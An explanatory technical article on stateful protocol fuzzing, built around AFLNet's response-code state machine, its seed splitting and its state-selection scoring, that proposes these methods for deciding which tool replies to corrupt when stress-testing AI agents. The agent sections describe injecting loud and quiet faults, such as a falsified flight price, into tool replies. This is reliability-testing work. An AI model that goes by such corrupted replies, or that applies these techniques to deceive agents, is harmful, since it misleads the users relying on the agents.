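# Stateful protocol fuzzing as a model for corrupting tool replies to AI agents

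## Protocol servers, tool-using agents and fuzzing

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which one program, the fuzzer, runs another on a very large number of automatically altered inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and other failures. Fuzzing is now routine. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, has helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to *InterceptFuzz* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2026).

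Stateful protocol fuzzing is the branch of fuzzing that tests servers, which exchange messages with other programs over a network and respond to each message in light of earlier ones. AI agents that use software tools also work by exchanging messages, and some testers now alter what a tool sends back to see what the agent does next. Protocol fuzzers have developed methods for deciding where in an exchange to make the next alteration, while agent testers mostly use a fixed rule or choose at random. Whether the fuzzers' methods would work for agents is an open question.

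### A login, message by message

A server is a program that provides services to other programs, called clients, over a network. Clients send requests, and the server sends back responses. A protocol defines which messages they can exchange and in what order.

The File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which moves files between machines, is a convenient example because it is old and readable. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows a session with LightFTP, a small FTP server. When the client connects, the server sends a greeting with the code 220. The client sends `USER foo`, and the server replies with 331, which means the user name is fine and a password is required. The client then sends `PASS foo` and gets 230, which means it is logged in. The client can create a directory with `MKD demo` (257) or upload a file with `STOR test.txt` (150 when the transfer starts, 226 when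 it ends) only after logging in.

These numbers are response codes. In the FTP standard, *File Transfer Protocol*, Postel and Reynolds (1985) intended the number for programs and the text beside it for people. A client reads the number to "determine what state to enter next". A first digit of 2 means the request is complete, 3 means the server needs something more before it can act, 4 means a temporary failure and 5 means a permanent one. Response codes were therefore designed to signal the server's state, well before fuzzers made use of them.

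*State* here means whatever in a system's past still affects how it will react to the next message. For example, Postel and Reynolds require a `PASS` request to come immediately after `USER`. A client that opens with `PASS foo` is offering a password for no account, and the standard provides code 503, bad sequence of commands, for such cases. The same request sent after `USER foo` produces 230, user logged in. Bernstein warns in *The USER, PASS, and ACCT verbs* that if a client skips the login, the server will probably reject nearly every other request with 530, not logged in. On servers that allow a second `USER` in mid-session, it clears the login and restarts the sequence.

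### The greybox loop

Most fuzzing research has dealt with programs that have no such past. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance* (2021) describes them as stateless, meaning that their behaviour depends only on the current input, and gives media-processing libraries as an example. Take a program that opens image files. A tester hands the fuzzer a few valid images, and these are the first seeds, a seed being a saved input from which the fuzzer makes new ones. Then a loop begins, which *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) and *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) set out in nearly the same steps:

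1. Choose a seed, and decide how many new inputs to make from it.
2. Copy the seed and alter the copy, for instance by swapping two blocks of bytes or pasting in a block from another seed.
3. Run the program on the altered copy.
4. If the program crashes, set the input aside for a person to inspect. If it doesn't crash but the run did something new, add the input to the seeds. Otherwise throw it away.

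"Something new" usually refers to code coverage, the record of which parts of the program a run executed. Coverage is commonly measured in branches, points where the program goes one way or another depending on a condition. If every earlier image sent the program one way at a branch and a new image sends it the other way, the fuzzer keeps the new image.

Keeping partial successes is what makes the method work, and an idealised calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a crash needs three particular alterations, each with a chance of one in 10,000. A fuzzer that has to hit all three at once needs about a trillion tries. If each correct alteration opens a new branch, so that the fuzzer saves the input and builds on it, about 30,000 tries will do. (Real fuzzers also spend effort on seeds that lead nowhere, so the gain is smaller in practice.)

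This is *greybox* fuzzing. A blackbox fuzzer observes only whether the program failed, while a whitebox fuzzer analyzes what the program's code does. Greybox fuzzers fall between the two and, according to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), accept approximate information in exchange for speed. The signal can therefore be crude, as long as it is quick to collect and tends to change when the program does something different.

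### Where single-input fuzzers get stuck

AFL, a greybox fuzzer from 2013 from which many later ones descend, restarts its target after every input. *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (Daniele, 2024) lists this among the main reasons AFL does badly on servers. If each input to the FTP server is a single request, AFL can try a million variants of `MKD demo`, but every one will reach a server where nobody has logged in, so it will mostly test the code that rejects requests. Daniele adds that fuzzers of this type cannot change the order of messages, cannot focus on a promising state because they do not track states, and do not use the server's responses.

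*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) uses the term *stateful bug* for a fault that only a specific sequence of messages reveals. In *AFLNET*, Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury report finding one in Live555, a video streaming server. A set-up request with an extra time range moves the server straight into its playing state, a transition that is not in the protocol's specification. A second message of more than 20,000 bytes then lets an attacker read memory that the server has already released.

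One workaround is to write a small program, called a harness, that logs in correctly and only then passes on the fuzzer's altered message. This protects the login, but each state of interest needs its own harness, and bugs that need two altered messages stay hidden. Another workaround is to put the whole session in one file, with separators between the messages, and let the fuzzer alter the file. Meng and colleagues object that the fuzzer then treats all messages alike, so it keeps corrupting the early requests when the interesting one comes late. It can also damage the separators.

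How much does this cost? Pham and colleagues compared their fuzzer AFLNet, which alters sequences of messages and reads the server's response codes to tell which state it has reached, with AFLnwe, a version of AFL that they extended only so far as to send its input over a network. They ran each tool 20 times for 24 hours per server. On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches. On Live555 the gain was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Their explanation is that valid Live555 sessions are shorter, and that most of the states which the recorded sessions had not already visited were error states. The penalty for ignoring state seems to depend on how deep the interesting behaviour lies. (AFLNet also splits a session into its separate messages before altering any of them, so the 121% prices the whole package and can't be credited to the response codes alone.)

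More recent evidence points the other way. Siroš and colleagues compared the packed-file workaround, which has no explicit idea of state, with an adapted AFLNet, which does. They tested both on two simulated wireless systems, the home-device network OpenThread and a model of Wi-Fi, and the packed file covered more branches in every campaign. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the two fuzzers ran on different underlying engines and message-type labels had to replace the response codes that these protocols lack. Daniele's description of stateless fuzzers as "almost totally ineffective" on stateful systems may still be fair to AFL when it is fed one message at a time. InterceptFuzz, which Siroš and colleagues built themselves, did best on both systems. It replays a recorded run-up without changes and then delivers one altered message. State-awareness can therefore help, but it depends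 on how a tool implements it.

### An agent, its tools and its transcript

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools such as a web search, a file reader or a payment service. The program gives the model the user's task and a list of tools. The model then produces either an answer or a *tool call*, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The program executes any call, adds the *tool reply* (whatever came back) to the transcript, and runs the model again on the whole transcript. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call. The full sequence of tool calls and tool replies in one run is the *trajectory*.

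In this simple design, the transcript is the agent's only working memory. A false tool reply therefore stays in the model's input for the rest of the run, alongside true replies that look much like it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under €300. The agent searches, finds a flight at €240, checks the baggage rules, books the flight, and emails the user a confirmation. A tester who sits between the agent and the search tool can make the *delivered reply*, which reaches the agent, differ from the *true reply*, which the tool returned. The tester might deliver a timeout error instead of the flight, the flight with its price field missing, or an ordinary-looking flight at €336.

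Corrupting tool replies is a form of fault injection, which means introducing controlled faults to see how a system copes. Similar faults occur in ordinary use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces incomplete replies to truncated data, changed field names to mismatched software versions, and outdated values to inconsistent caches. *AgentCheck* (2026) adds subtler faults, such as an empty result with no error or a reply to a different question from the one asked.

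*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents a simple layer for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. For each call, the layer reads the tool's name and arguments, determines whether to alter the reply, forwards the call to the real tool, makes any alteration, and logs the call. Neither the agent nor the tool needs to be modified. InterceptFuzz does much the same to network packets in transit.

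Whether a fault is loud or quiet matters more than the exact list of faults. A *loud* fault shows an error, as the timeout does, while a *quiet* fault, like the €336 flight, looks normal but is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected both kinds into multi-step tasks with six models. The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had been tampered with, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect quiet faults.

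### Which reply to corrupt next

Which tool reply a fault corrupts can matter as much as the fault itself. If the Lisbon price is raised to €336 in the search result, the agent may drop a flight that it should have booked. If the price is raised in the booking confirmation instead, the purchase has already gone through, and the worst likely outcome is a needless cancellation or a wrong email. The effect also depends on what happens next. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the truth in time, only after the error has had its effect, or never, and that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in this respect.

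A tester can't try every combination of faults and replies. Kraishan used 24 tasks and four types of fault, and the benchmark's own solutions took a median of seven calls. Corrupting each reply once with each fault would take roughly 24 × 7 × 4 = 672 runs per model, and allowing two faults in a run would add about 8,000 more. Kraishan's basic design had 192 fault trials per model. Two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so one run per placement is also weak evidence of a fault's effect.

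Testers therefore sample faults, usually by crude methods. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injected fault by its target boundary, activation condition and operator, which specify where, when and how the fault is introduced. Kraishan injected each fault at the first suitable call once the step count reached half the number of user turns in the task. Of these faults, 42.1% fired at the first or second step, which leaves the later parts of a trajectory thinly tested. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead injects faults at a set rate per tool step. At a rate of 0.1, and with independent draws, about half of all seven-step runs would contain at least one fault (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52), but most faults would occur in situations the agent often reaches and few in unusual ones. Neither method uses the results of one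 run to decide where to inject the next fault.

As in protocol fuzzing, a tester with a limited number of runs still has to decide which reply to corrupt next and in which situation. It is also an open question whether the replies seen so far can guide that choice.

Code coverage, the standard greybox signal, is of little use for this. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VeriGrey* that an agent executes the same surrounding code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, because the neural network makes the decision. They use the sequence of tools that the agent invokes as their signal instead. The trajectory also includes the tool replies, which resemble a server's responses in some respects. They are short, arrive in order and often reveal the current situation. But unlike FTP's reply codes, which Postel and Reynolds designed to identify a state, tool replies were not designed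 for that purpose, and no published system appears to use them that way to choose its next corruption.

A good answer would serve training as well as testing. PALADIN, a system that Kraishan describes, injects errors into recorded agent trajectories and trains agents to recover from them; its developers report that recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. Each training episode, or complete practice run, takes about as many resources as a test run. Any fault that makes the agent fail is useful for testing, but training benefits most from faults that the agent handles correctly some of the time, because the agent learns little from an episode that always goes well or always goes badly.

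## How AFLNet infers a state machine from response codes

AFLNet starts with an executable server program, recorded traffic between that server and an ordinary client, and a graph of the server's states, which may be empty. At the end of a campaign, it returns the message sequences that crashed the server, its collection of seeds, and the updated graph. Meng and colleagues, who give the algorithm in full, call this graph the *implemented protocol state machine* (IPSM) because it describes what the server program does, which may differ from the protocol's specification. The more general term is *inferred state machine*.

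AFLNet does not need anyone to write down the protocol's states or message formats beforehand. BooFuzz, an older kind of protocol fuzzer, needs a person to supply both, usually from a long prose specification. AFLNet alters messages recorded from a real client, so the server can still interpret much of what it sends.

### Preparing the seeds

To get a first seed, the tester records the traffic between an ordinary client and the server with a tool such as tcpdump, then extracts the client's requests. AFLNet splits these into separate messages, which only requires knowing how a message begins and ends. An FTP request, for example, begins with a valid command such as `USER` and ends with a carriage return and a line feed.

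AFLNet then acts as the client. It starts the server, connects, and sends one request at a time, reading each response before sending the next request. It waits because many servers, including LightFTP, break off the exchange if a new request arrives too early. AFLNet monitors the connection and continues as soon as it can, which Meng and colleagues found was about three times as fast as using a fixed delay. After the last request, it closes the connection and terminates the server so that the next sequence runs on a fresh one.

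AFLNet takes the code from each response and ignores most of the rest. Each new protocol therefore needs two small functions, one to split the requests and one to find the codes in the responses. Meng and colleagues needed only 200 lines of C for the four protocols in their evaluation.

AFLNet also annotates every message in the seed with the codes seen up to that point. In the LightFTP session, it annotates `USER foo` with 220, 331 and `PASS foo` with 220, 331, 230. AFLNet later uses these annotations to determine how much of the session it must replay to reach a given state.

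### Building the graph

Each distinct code becomes a node in the graph, and each pair of consecutive codes becomes an edge labelled with its request and response. The recorded LightFTP session consists of a login, `MKD demo` to create a directory, `CWD demo` to enter it, an upload, `LIST` to show its contents, and `QUIT`. The server's codes are 220, 331, 230, 257, 250, 150, 226, 150, 226 and 221. The graph has eight nodes, and the nine steps between codes produce eight edges because the step from 150 to 226 occurs twice.

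The graph is a rough summary of the session. The upload and the listing both produce 150 and then 226, so the node 226 doesn't distinguish a client that has uploaded a file from one that has also listed the directory. The graph also has separate states for 230, 257, 250 and 226, although the client is logged in after each of them and may send much the same requests.

AFLNet builds its graph as a by-product of fuzzing, so the graph covers only what the fuzzer has happened to trigger. Pham and colleagues mention active learning, a more thorough method in which an algorithm systematically queries the server to infer its state machine.

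Errors in the inferred graph are tolerable because AFLNet uses the graph to decide where to focus its fuzzing, never to compose messages. A wrong edge can waste effort, but it can't produce a false crash, because every crash comes with the messages that AFLNet sent to a running server.

### The loop

With the seeds and the first graph in place, AFLNet repeats a version of the greybox loop in which the input is a whole session:

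1. Choose a seed. AFLNet works through its seeds in queue order as long as this keeps turning up something new. When it has found nothing for a set time, it first picks a state from the graph, by rules that the next section explains, and then a seed that reaches this state.
2. Split the seed into a part to replay unchanged, a part to alter, and a remainder.
3. Decide how many variants to make. AFLNet leaves this to AFL's existing rule, which gives more variants to short seeds that run quickly.
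4. For each variant, alter the middle part, send the whole sequence to the server, and read the codes.
5. Save, keep or discard the variant as AFL would, except that a new state or transition now counts as something new, just as a new code branch does. Add whatever a kept variant has shown to the graph.

To create a variant, AFLNet can replace, insert, duplicate or delete whole messages, taking replacements from a pool of recorded and previously generated ones. This lets it try sessions that no ordinary client would produce, such as one that sends the password twice or skips it. It can also flip bits and overwrite, insert or remove blocks of bytes, as AFL does with files. It usually combines several changes in one variant.

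### Prefix, altered part and suffix

Suppose AFLNet has chosen a state *s* and a seed *M*, which is a sequence of messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ. It divides the seed as follows:

- The **prefix**, *M*₁, runs from the start of the session up to and including the message after which the server first shows *s*.
- The **altered part**, *M*₂, contains the messages that the client sends next, while the server is in *s*.
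- The **suffix**, *M*₃, is everything that remains.

The new sequence is *M*′ = ⟨*M*₁, mutate(*M*₂), *M*₃⟩. Since AFLNet leaves the prefix alone, the server should arrive in *s* again, and the alteration should meet it there. (When AFLNet has taken a seed in queue order and has no state in mind, it alters a randomly chosen stretch of the session.)

Meng and colleagues' formal definition of *M*₂ is slightly different: the longest run of messages that adds no states to those already seen after the prefix. Read strictly, this leaves *M*₂ empty for state 331 in the LightFTP session, because `PASS foo` takes the server straight to 230. Their worked example, however, puts `PASS foo` in *M*₂. The example's looser reading is more useful, because the request that normally takes a server out of a state is often the one worth altering.

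AFLNet still sends the suffix after the altered message because, as Pham and colleagues noticed in their first experiments, an altered request may leave the server's immediate response unchanged and only affect later ones. For example, if AFLNet turns `MKD demo` into `MKD dem`, the server creates a directory called `dem` and responds with 257, exactly as before. When the suffix arrives with `CWD demo`, the server has to refuse because that directory doesn't exist. If AFLNet had stopped after the altered message, it would have seen only the usual sequence of codes.

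### A wrong password

Pham et al. and Meng et al. illustrate the method with the same LightFTP session. AFLNet has one seed and has chosen state 331, in which the server is waiting for the password. The prefix is therefore `USER foo`, the altered part is `PASS foo`, and the suffix runs from `MKD demo` to `QUIT`. In one of the variants AFLNet makes, `PASS foo` becomes `PASS bar`.

| Request | Code in the recorded session | Code in the altered session |
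|---|---|---|
| (server's greeting) | 220 | 220 |
| `USER foo` | 331 | 331 |
| `PASS foo`, altered to `PASS bar` | 230 | 530 |
| `MKD demo` | 257 | 530 |
| `CWD demo` | 250 | 530 |
| `STOR test.txt` | 150, 226 | 530 |
| `LIST` | 150, 226 | 530 |
| `QUIT` | 221 | 221 |

The server rejects the password with 530 (not logged in). AFLNet still sends the suffix, and the server responds to each command that requires a login with another 530. These repeated responses appear in the graph as a loop from 530 to itself. `QUIT` works without a login, so the session ends with 221.

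The run added one state and three transitions: 331 to 530, 530 to 530, and 530 to 221. Two of these transitions come from the suffix. AFLNet adds the sequence to its seeds.

A rejected password is not a bug, but AFLNet keeps the sequence because it can now start from a failed login. If it later chooses state 530 and this seed, the prefix becomes `USER foo`, `PASS bar`, and the altered part covers all four commands that the server refused. AFLNet might then insert `USER foo` and `PASS foo` among them, which tests whether the server recovers properly when a client retries after a failed login. To produce that session directly from the recorded one, AFLNet would have had to introduce both the wrong password and the second attempt in a single variant.

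### Recording transitions in the coverage map

To decide whether a run has shown anything new, AFLNet needs a quick record of everything it has seen. AFL already has one for code. It is known as the *bitmap*, although it is really an array of small counters, and in AFL++, a successor to AFL, it takes up 64 KB by default according to documentation on Mintlify. That gives 65,536 counters of one byte each. Whenever the program passes from one block of code to another, AFL works out an index from the two blocks and adds one to the counter at that index:

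`index = cur_loc ⊕ (prev_loc ≫ 1)`

Here `cur_loc` and `prev_loc` are the numbers of the current and previous blocks, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The one-bit shift (≫ 1) gives a step from A to B a different index from a step from B to A. Pairs of blocks carry more information than single blocks. For example, AFL++'s *Technical Details* compares the runs A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E, which visit the same five blocks but differ in three of their four steps.

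AFLNet treats server states in the same way. It reserves the first part of the bitmap, `SHIFT_SIZE` entries long, for state transitions and moves the code coverage into the rest. The index for a transition is

`index = (prev_state × STATE_SIZE + cur_state) mod SHIFT_SIZE`

States are numbered from 1, and the formula uses the two states' numbers instead of their response codes. `STATE_SIZE` is the largest number of states the tester expects. Meng and colleagues set it to 256 and gave half of the bitmap to states, so `SHIFT_SIZE` is 32,768 if the bitmap has 65,536 entries.

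Suppose AFLNet numbers the LightFTP codes in order of first appearance. Then 220 is state 1, 331 is state 2, 230 is state 3, and 530, which arrives after the eight original codes, is state 9. The transition from 331 to 530 has the index (2 × 256 + 9) mod 32,768 = 521, while the ordinary login, from 331 to 230, has the index 515. Entry 521 was empty, so AFLNet recognises the transition as new. It needs no separate entries for states, because a server can't enter a new state in mid-session without making a new transition. AFLNet also keeps sequences that raise a counter above its earlier values, so it may keep a session that repeats the 530 loop more times than before.

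The formula works like a table with one row per previous state and one column per current state. With these settings, the table has only 128 rows (32,768 / 256). State 129 therefore shares a row with state 1, and a new transition out of one can look like an old transition out of the other. This hardly matters for an FTP server with a few dozen codes. But on OpenSSH, a server for encrypted remote logins, Meng and colleagues counted 35,434 transitions on average. If their bitmap had the default size, it had fewer entries than that, so some transitions must have shared an entry.

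Code coverage loses some precision as well. According to AFL++'s figures for a full-sized map, about 7% of branches collide in a program with 10,000 branches and about 14% in one with 20,000. Halving the map should increase collisions roughly as much as doubling the number of branches. Meng and colleagues justify the trade-off by noting that the map often has many empty entries anyway.

### What AFLNet takes for granted

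AFLNet relies on the server being *deterministic*, so that sending the same messages again takes it through the same states. Otherwise, replaying the prefix doesn't guarantee that the server is in the chosen state when the altered part arrives, and the notes attached to the seed become unreliable.

Real servers often need some preparation before this holds. Live555, a video streaming server, gives each connection a random session ID, which the client must repeat in later requests. A recorded session contains the old ID, so the server rejects most of it. In the instructions that accompany the tool, Pham and colleagues solve this by modifying Live555 to always issue the same ID. On FTP servers, files outlive the server process, so if an earlier run has left a directory called `demo`, `MKD demo` fails the next time. The leftover directory would also hide the effect of the `MKD dem` alteration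 described above, because `CWD demo` would succeed. AFLNet lets the tester supply a script that deletes such leftovers between runs.

Some variation is harder to remove. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) points out that many network protocols are state machines in theory but behave unpredictably in practice, for instance because packets get lost. When researchers learn a state machine by active queries, a single contradictory response can spoil the model or force the algorithm to start again. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) handles this by repeating a query when its responses conflict and taking the majority result, with 13 votes.

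AFLNet's published algorithm has no such vote. It adds a transition the first time it observes one and never removes any, so a chance timeout could leave a permanent edge in the graph. Siroš and colleagues acknowledge that InterceptFuzz, a newer tool, doesn't check whether a replayed prefix takes its recorded course. If the replay diverged, the tool wouldn't detect it and would send the altered packet to a target in the wrong state.

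AFLNet also assumes that the response identifies the state. Even for FTP, a favourable case, *APFuzz* (2026) objects that the codes have no direct link to protocol states, because a code such as 200 acknowledges several different kinds of request. Live555 is worse because it responds with 200 to every successful request, whatever state it is in. Pham and colleagues offer a patch that splits the resulting single large state into smaller ones, so that AFLNet can distinguish more states.

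Some protocols have no response codes. *StateAFL* (2021) explains that for DTLS, which encrypts traffic sent as separate packets, AFLNet's developers made up a code by joining the message's content type and message type. Meng and colleagues suggest that testers who have the source code should make the server print a label for its current state. In all these cases a person decides what counts as a state, and developers of later fuzzers have looked for definitions that depend less on such decisions.

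AFLNet must reset the server after each sequence, which it does by terminating the program. Every run therefore begins at the greeting and replays the whole prefix, so states deep in a session take longer to test than shallow ones. AFLNet may also miss a crash if it stops the server before the server finishes processing the last request. An optional mode reduces this risk but makes runs slower.

### The shortcut in Live555

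The best-known result of this method is the Live555 bug mentioned earlier. Live555 implements the Real-Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), in which a client sends a `SETUP` request and then a `PLAY` request. The server is supposed to go from its initial state, INIT, to READY and only then to PLAY. AFLNet found a `SETUP` request that makes the server skip READY because the request also carries a `Range` value.

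Meng and colleagues call this transition unintentional, but a comment in the Live555 source code, which Pham and colleagues reproduce, suggests that the programmer knew about it: "This isn't legal, but some clients do this to combine SETUP and PLAY". The shortcut did no harm by itself, but AFLNet kept the message sequence that revealed it and continued to alter that sequence until an oversized second message exposed the memory error, which lets an attacker read up to 8 bytes.

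The bug is now CVE-2019-7314 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2019-7314 Detail*, in the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes it as a mistake in how the server terminates a stream and gives a crash as the likely effect. *CVE-2019-7314* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10. LIVE555's developers fixed the bug in the 3 February 2019 release and thanked Pham and Böhme for reporting it.

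AFLNet needed 1 hour and 38 minutes on average to find the bug. BooFuzz and AFLnwe, the network version of AFL, failed to find it in 24 hours. BooFuzz had little chance, because it generates sessions from a model of the official protocol and the shortcut isn't part of that protocol. AFLnwe found the other three bugs in the experiment, between 3 and 44 minutes later than AFLNet, so AFLNet's main advantage over AFLnwe on Live555 was finding this one bug.

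It isn't clear how much the response codes helped. A `SETUP` request with a `Range` value probably also runs code that an ordinary `SETUP` request doesn't, so AFLNet might have kept the sequence just because it reached a new branch. AFLNet's handling of separate messages may have helped too, as in the comparison of branch coverage. Testing a version of AFLNet that ignored the codes would have distinguished these explanations, but Pham and colleagues didn't run one.

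The second new bug that AFLNet found in Live555, CVE-2019-15232, occurred because the server could issue the same session ID twice in a row, which confused the parts that read certain video files, according to LIVE555's change log. Random IDs would rarely repeat this way, but the modification that makes Live555 deterministic gives every session the same ID. If Pham and colleagues used that modification in the experiment, they probably made the bug far easier to trigger than it was in the original server. This would also have helped AFLnwe, which found the bug in 34 minutes.

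## Choosing the next state to fuzz, and how much state feedback helps

Response codes help AFLNet decide which altered sequences to save and which state to fuzz next. Pham and colleagues evaluated the fuzzer as a whole, but later researchers have swapped or removed one part at a time.

### Three counters and a score

For every state in its graph, AFLNet keeps three counters:

- `fuzzs`: how many altered sequences have passed through the state
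- `selected_times`: how many times AFLNet has chosen the state to work on
- `paths_discovered`: how many sequences worth saving came out of those choices

Meng and colleagues explain the reasoning. A state that few altered sequences reach may be a blind spot. A state that AFLNet has rarely chosen is probably a recent discovery, and a state that has already led to new code or new transitions may lead to more. The first two considerations favour neglected states and the third favours productive ones, so AFLNet has to weigh them against each other. It does this with a single score. Généreux (2025), in *Syntax-Aware Greybox Protocol Fuzzing*, gives the formula:

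`score = ⌈1000 × 2^(−log₁₀(log₁₀(fuzzs + 1) × selected_times + 1)) × 2^(ln(paths_discovered + 1))⌉`

The outer brackets mean rounding up. The formula is simpler than it looks, because 2 raised to the logarithm of a number is just a power of that number. Apart from the rounding, it amounts to

`score ≈ 1000 × (paths_discovered + 1)^0.69 / (selected_times × log₁₀(fuzzs + 1) + 1)^0.30`

Take two states from the LightFTP example, with counts invented for the purpose:

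| | State 230 (logged in) | State 530 (not logged in) |
|---|---|---|
| `fuzzs` | 99,999 | 999 |
| `selected_times` | 40 | 5 |
| `paths_discovered` | 24 | 2 |
| `selected_times` × log₁₀(`fuzzs` + 1) + 1 | 40 × 5 + 1 = 201 | 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 |
| Factor for neglect | 0.203 | 0.434 |
| Factor for yield | 9.31 | 2.14 |
| Score | 1,887 | 930 |

AFLNet first takes the states in turn, then chooses each one with a probability proportional to its score. If these were the only two states, it would choose state 230 about two-thirds of the time.

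The yield counter has the most influence on a state's score, and it is a running total rather than a rate. If two states yield equally often per choice, the one AFLNet has chosen more often will score higher, so a state that gets lucky early tends to keep being chosen. The amount of traffic through a state hardly affects its score. If a thousand times as many sequences had passed through state 530, its score would fall only from 930 to 762. Meng and colleagues describe the probability of choosing a state as inversely proportional to its share of the traffic, a far stronger effect than the formula produces.

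After AFLNet chooses a state, it picks a seed that reaches it. If fewer than ten such seeds are available, it takes them in turn. Otherwise, it favours the original recordings, seeds it created while working on that state, and seeds it hasn't yet altered for that state.

### Simpler rules and cleverer ones

AFLNet also offers random choice and round-robin, which takes the states in turn throughout. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance of Stateful Network* (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021) compared both with the score on six servers, running each rule five times for 24 hours. On every server, the three rules ended within 1.2% of each other in branch coverage, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On LightFTP, random choice reached slightly higher coverage than the score. Généreux gives ten runs as the accepted minimum for such tests, so with only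 five the experiment could have missed a small advantage, though probably not a large one.

Liu and colleagues suspected two faults in AFLNet: its score balances neglected and productive states by intuition rather than theory, and its graph can merge situations that should be separate. In their example, a client sends `NLST *`, which asks an FTP server to list the files that match a pattern. Straight after login, there is nothing to match. If the client has first created a directory and uploaded a file, the same request exercises much more of the pattern-matching code. But the server responds with 250 to both a successful upload and a successful listing, so AFLNet treats both situations as one state. The many unproductive requests then lower the score of the state that also contains the productive one.

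Their alternative, AFLNetLegion, replaces the graph with a tree in which each node stands for the whole series of codes since the start of the session. A 250 that follows an upload and a 250 that follows a bare login are now different nodes. To choose a node, the fuzzer starts at the root and moves down, at each level taking the option with the highest value. One of the options is to stop and start fuzzing there. The value comes from a formula called UCT, which is common in programs that play board games:

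`UCT = D/S + ρ × √(2 ln P / S)`

*D* is the number of new code series found by choosing the node, *S* is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, *P* is the number of times it has chosen the node's parent, and ρ is a constant. A node the fuzzer has never chosen has infinite value. The first term is the average number of new code series found per choice, and the second is large when the fuzzer has chosen the node rarely compared with its parent.

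States 230 and 530 both follow 331, so they can share a parent in the tree. If the fuzzer has chosen the parent 45 times, ρ is 1, and *D* and *S* are the yield and selection counters in the table, then state 230 has the value 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04 and state 530 has 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63. AFLNetLegion therefore chooses 530, whereas AFLNet scores 230 twice as high as 530. AFLNetLegion also switches states sooner. If 530 yields nothing more, it returns to 230 after six more choices of 530. AFLNet would have to choose 230 another 300 to 400 times without a find before 230's score fell to 530's.

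AFLNetLegion worked well on the problem that inspired it. Liu and colleagues ran each fuzzer 50 times for 12 hours on the FTP server ProFTPD and looked at ten special cases in its pattern-matching code. AFLNetLegion was at least twice as likely as AFLNet to reach each case. None of the 50 AFLNet runs reached the case that requires a pattern with an opening square bracket and, some characters later, a closing one. AFLNetLegion sent over 15 times as many `NLST` requests as AFLNet, although the two sent similar numbers of requests overall. However, Liu and colleagues picked these ten cases because they resembled the example, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it is useful.

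The advantage nearly disappeared across whole servers. Compared with the best of AFLNet's three rules on each server, AFLNetLegion made no significant difference on LightFTP, OpenSSL and the mail server Exim. It covered less than 2.5% more branches on ProFTPD and Live555, and 22% fewer on OpenSSH.

The formula needs frequent finds to guide the choice of node. On ProFTPD, about half of AFLNetLegion's sequences produced a new series of codes, but on OpenSSH fewer than 1.2% did. With so few finds, *D*/*S* is close to zero everywhere, and the fuzzer goes to whichever node it has chosen least. The tree also helped little on OpenSSH because the start of the session was the best place to fuzz. Using its own rule, AFLNet found 89% of its new series there, where there is no prefix to preserve.

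Choosing at random within the tree was worse still on almost every server. The fuzzer decides at each level whether to stop or continue, so its chance of reaching a node shrinks exponentially with depth. On OpenSSH, it chose each child node about half as often as the parent. Random choice from AFLNet's flat list of states doesn't have this problem, which may be why it does so well as a baseline.

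Borcherding and colleagues (2023) treated state selection as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while paying to play them. Each state is a machine, and new discoveries are the winnings. According to Meng and colleagues, the fuzzer was kept out of deeper states by this approach and covered less code than AFLNet.

SMGFuzz, an unpublished fuzzer that Généreux describes, reverses the order and chooses a seed before a state. It covered 12.48% more branches on average across 11 servers, but without one of them the average change is negative. SMGFuzz also cuts off each session at the first command that ends it, such as `QUIT`, which let it run 40% more sequences on one server. Any gain may therefore come partly from speed and not only from the order of selection.

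Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why such different rules give such similar results. The first is that AFLNet is too slow for the choice to matter. It runs about 20 sequences per second, or 1.7 million in a day, which is hundreds of times slower than fuzzers that test programs with files, so even a well-chosen state gets few attempts. Meng and colleagues also attribute this to speed, though nobody in these experiments repeated the comparison on a faster fuzzer. Liu and colleagues' second reason is that most randomly altered messages are malformed, so the server rejects them whichever state it is in. A third possibility is that response codes are the wrong states to choose between. *APFuzz* takes this view and identifies states by variables in the server's code, but leaves AFLNet's selection strategy unchanged.

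### Switching the signals off

To find out what state feedback contributes, Meng and colleagues built versions of AFLNet with parts switched off. They ran each version ten times for 24 hours on 12 servers from ProFuzzBench, the standard benchmark for protocol fuzzers. An experiment of this kind is called an *ablation*. Four comparisons matter here:

| Comparison | Branches covered | Transitions recorded |
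|---|---|---|
| State feedback alone, against no feedback | clearly more on 6 of 12 servers | – |
| Code and state feedback, against code feedback alone | +0.01% on average | +35.67 times on average |
| Mixed seed choice, against queue order alone | −0.52% on average | +5.77% on average |
| Mixed seed choice, against state-based choice alone | +1.65% on average | +12.77% on average |

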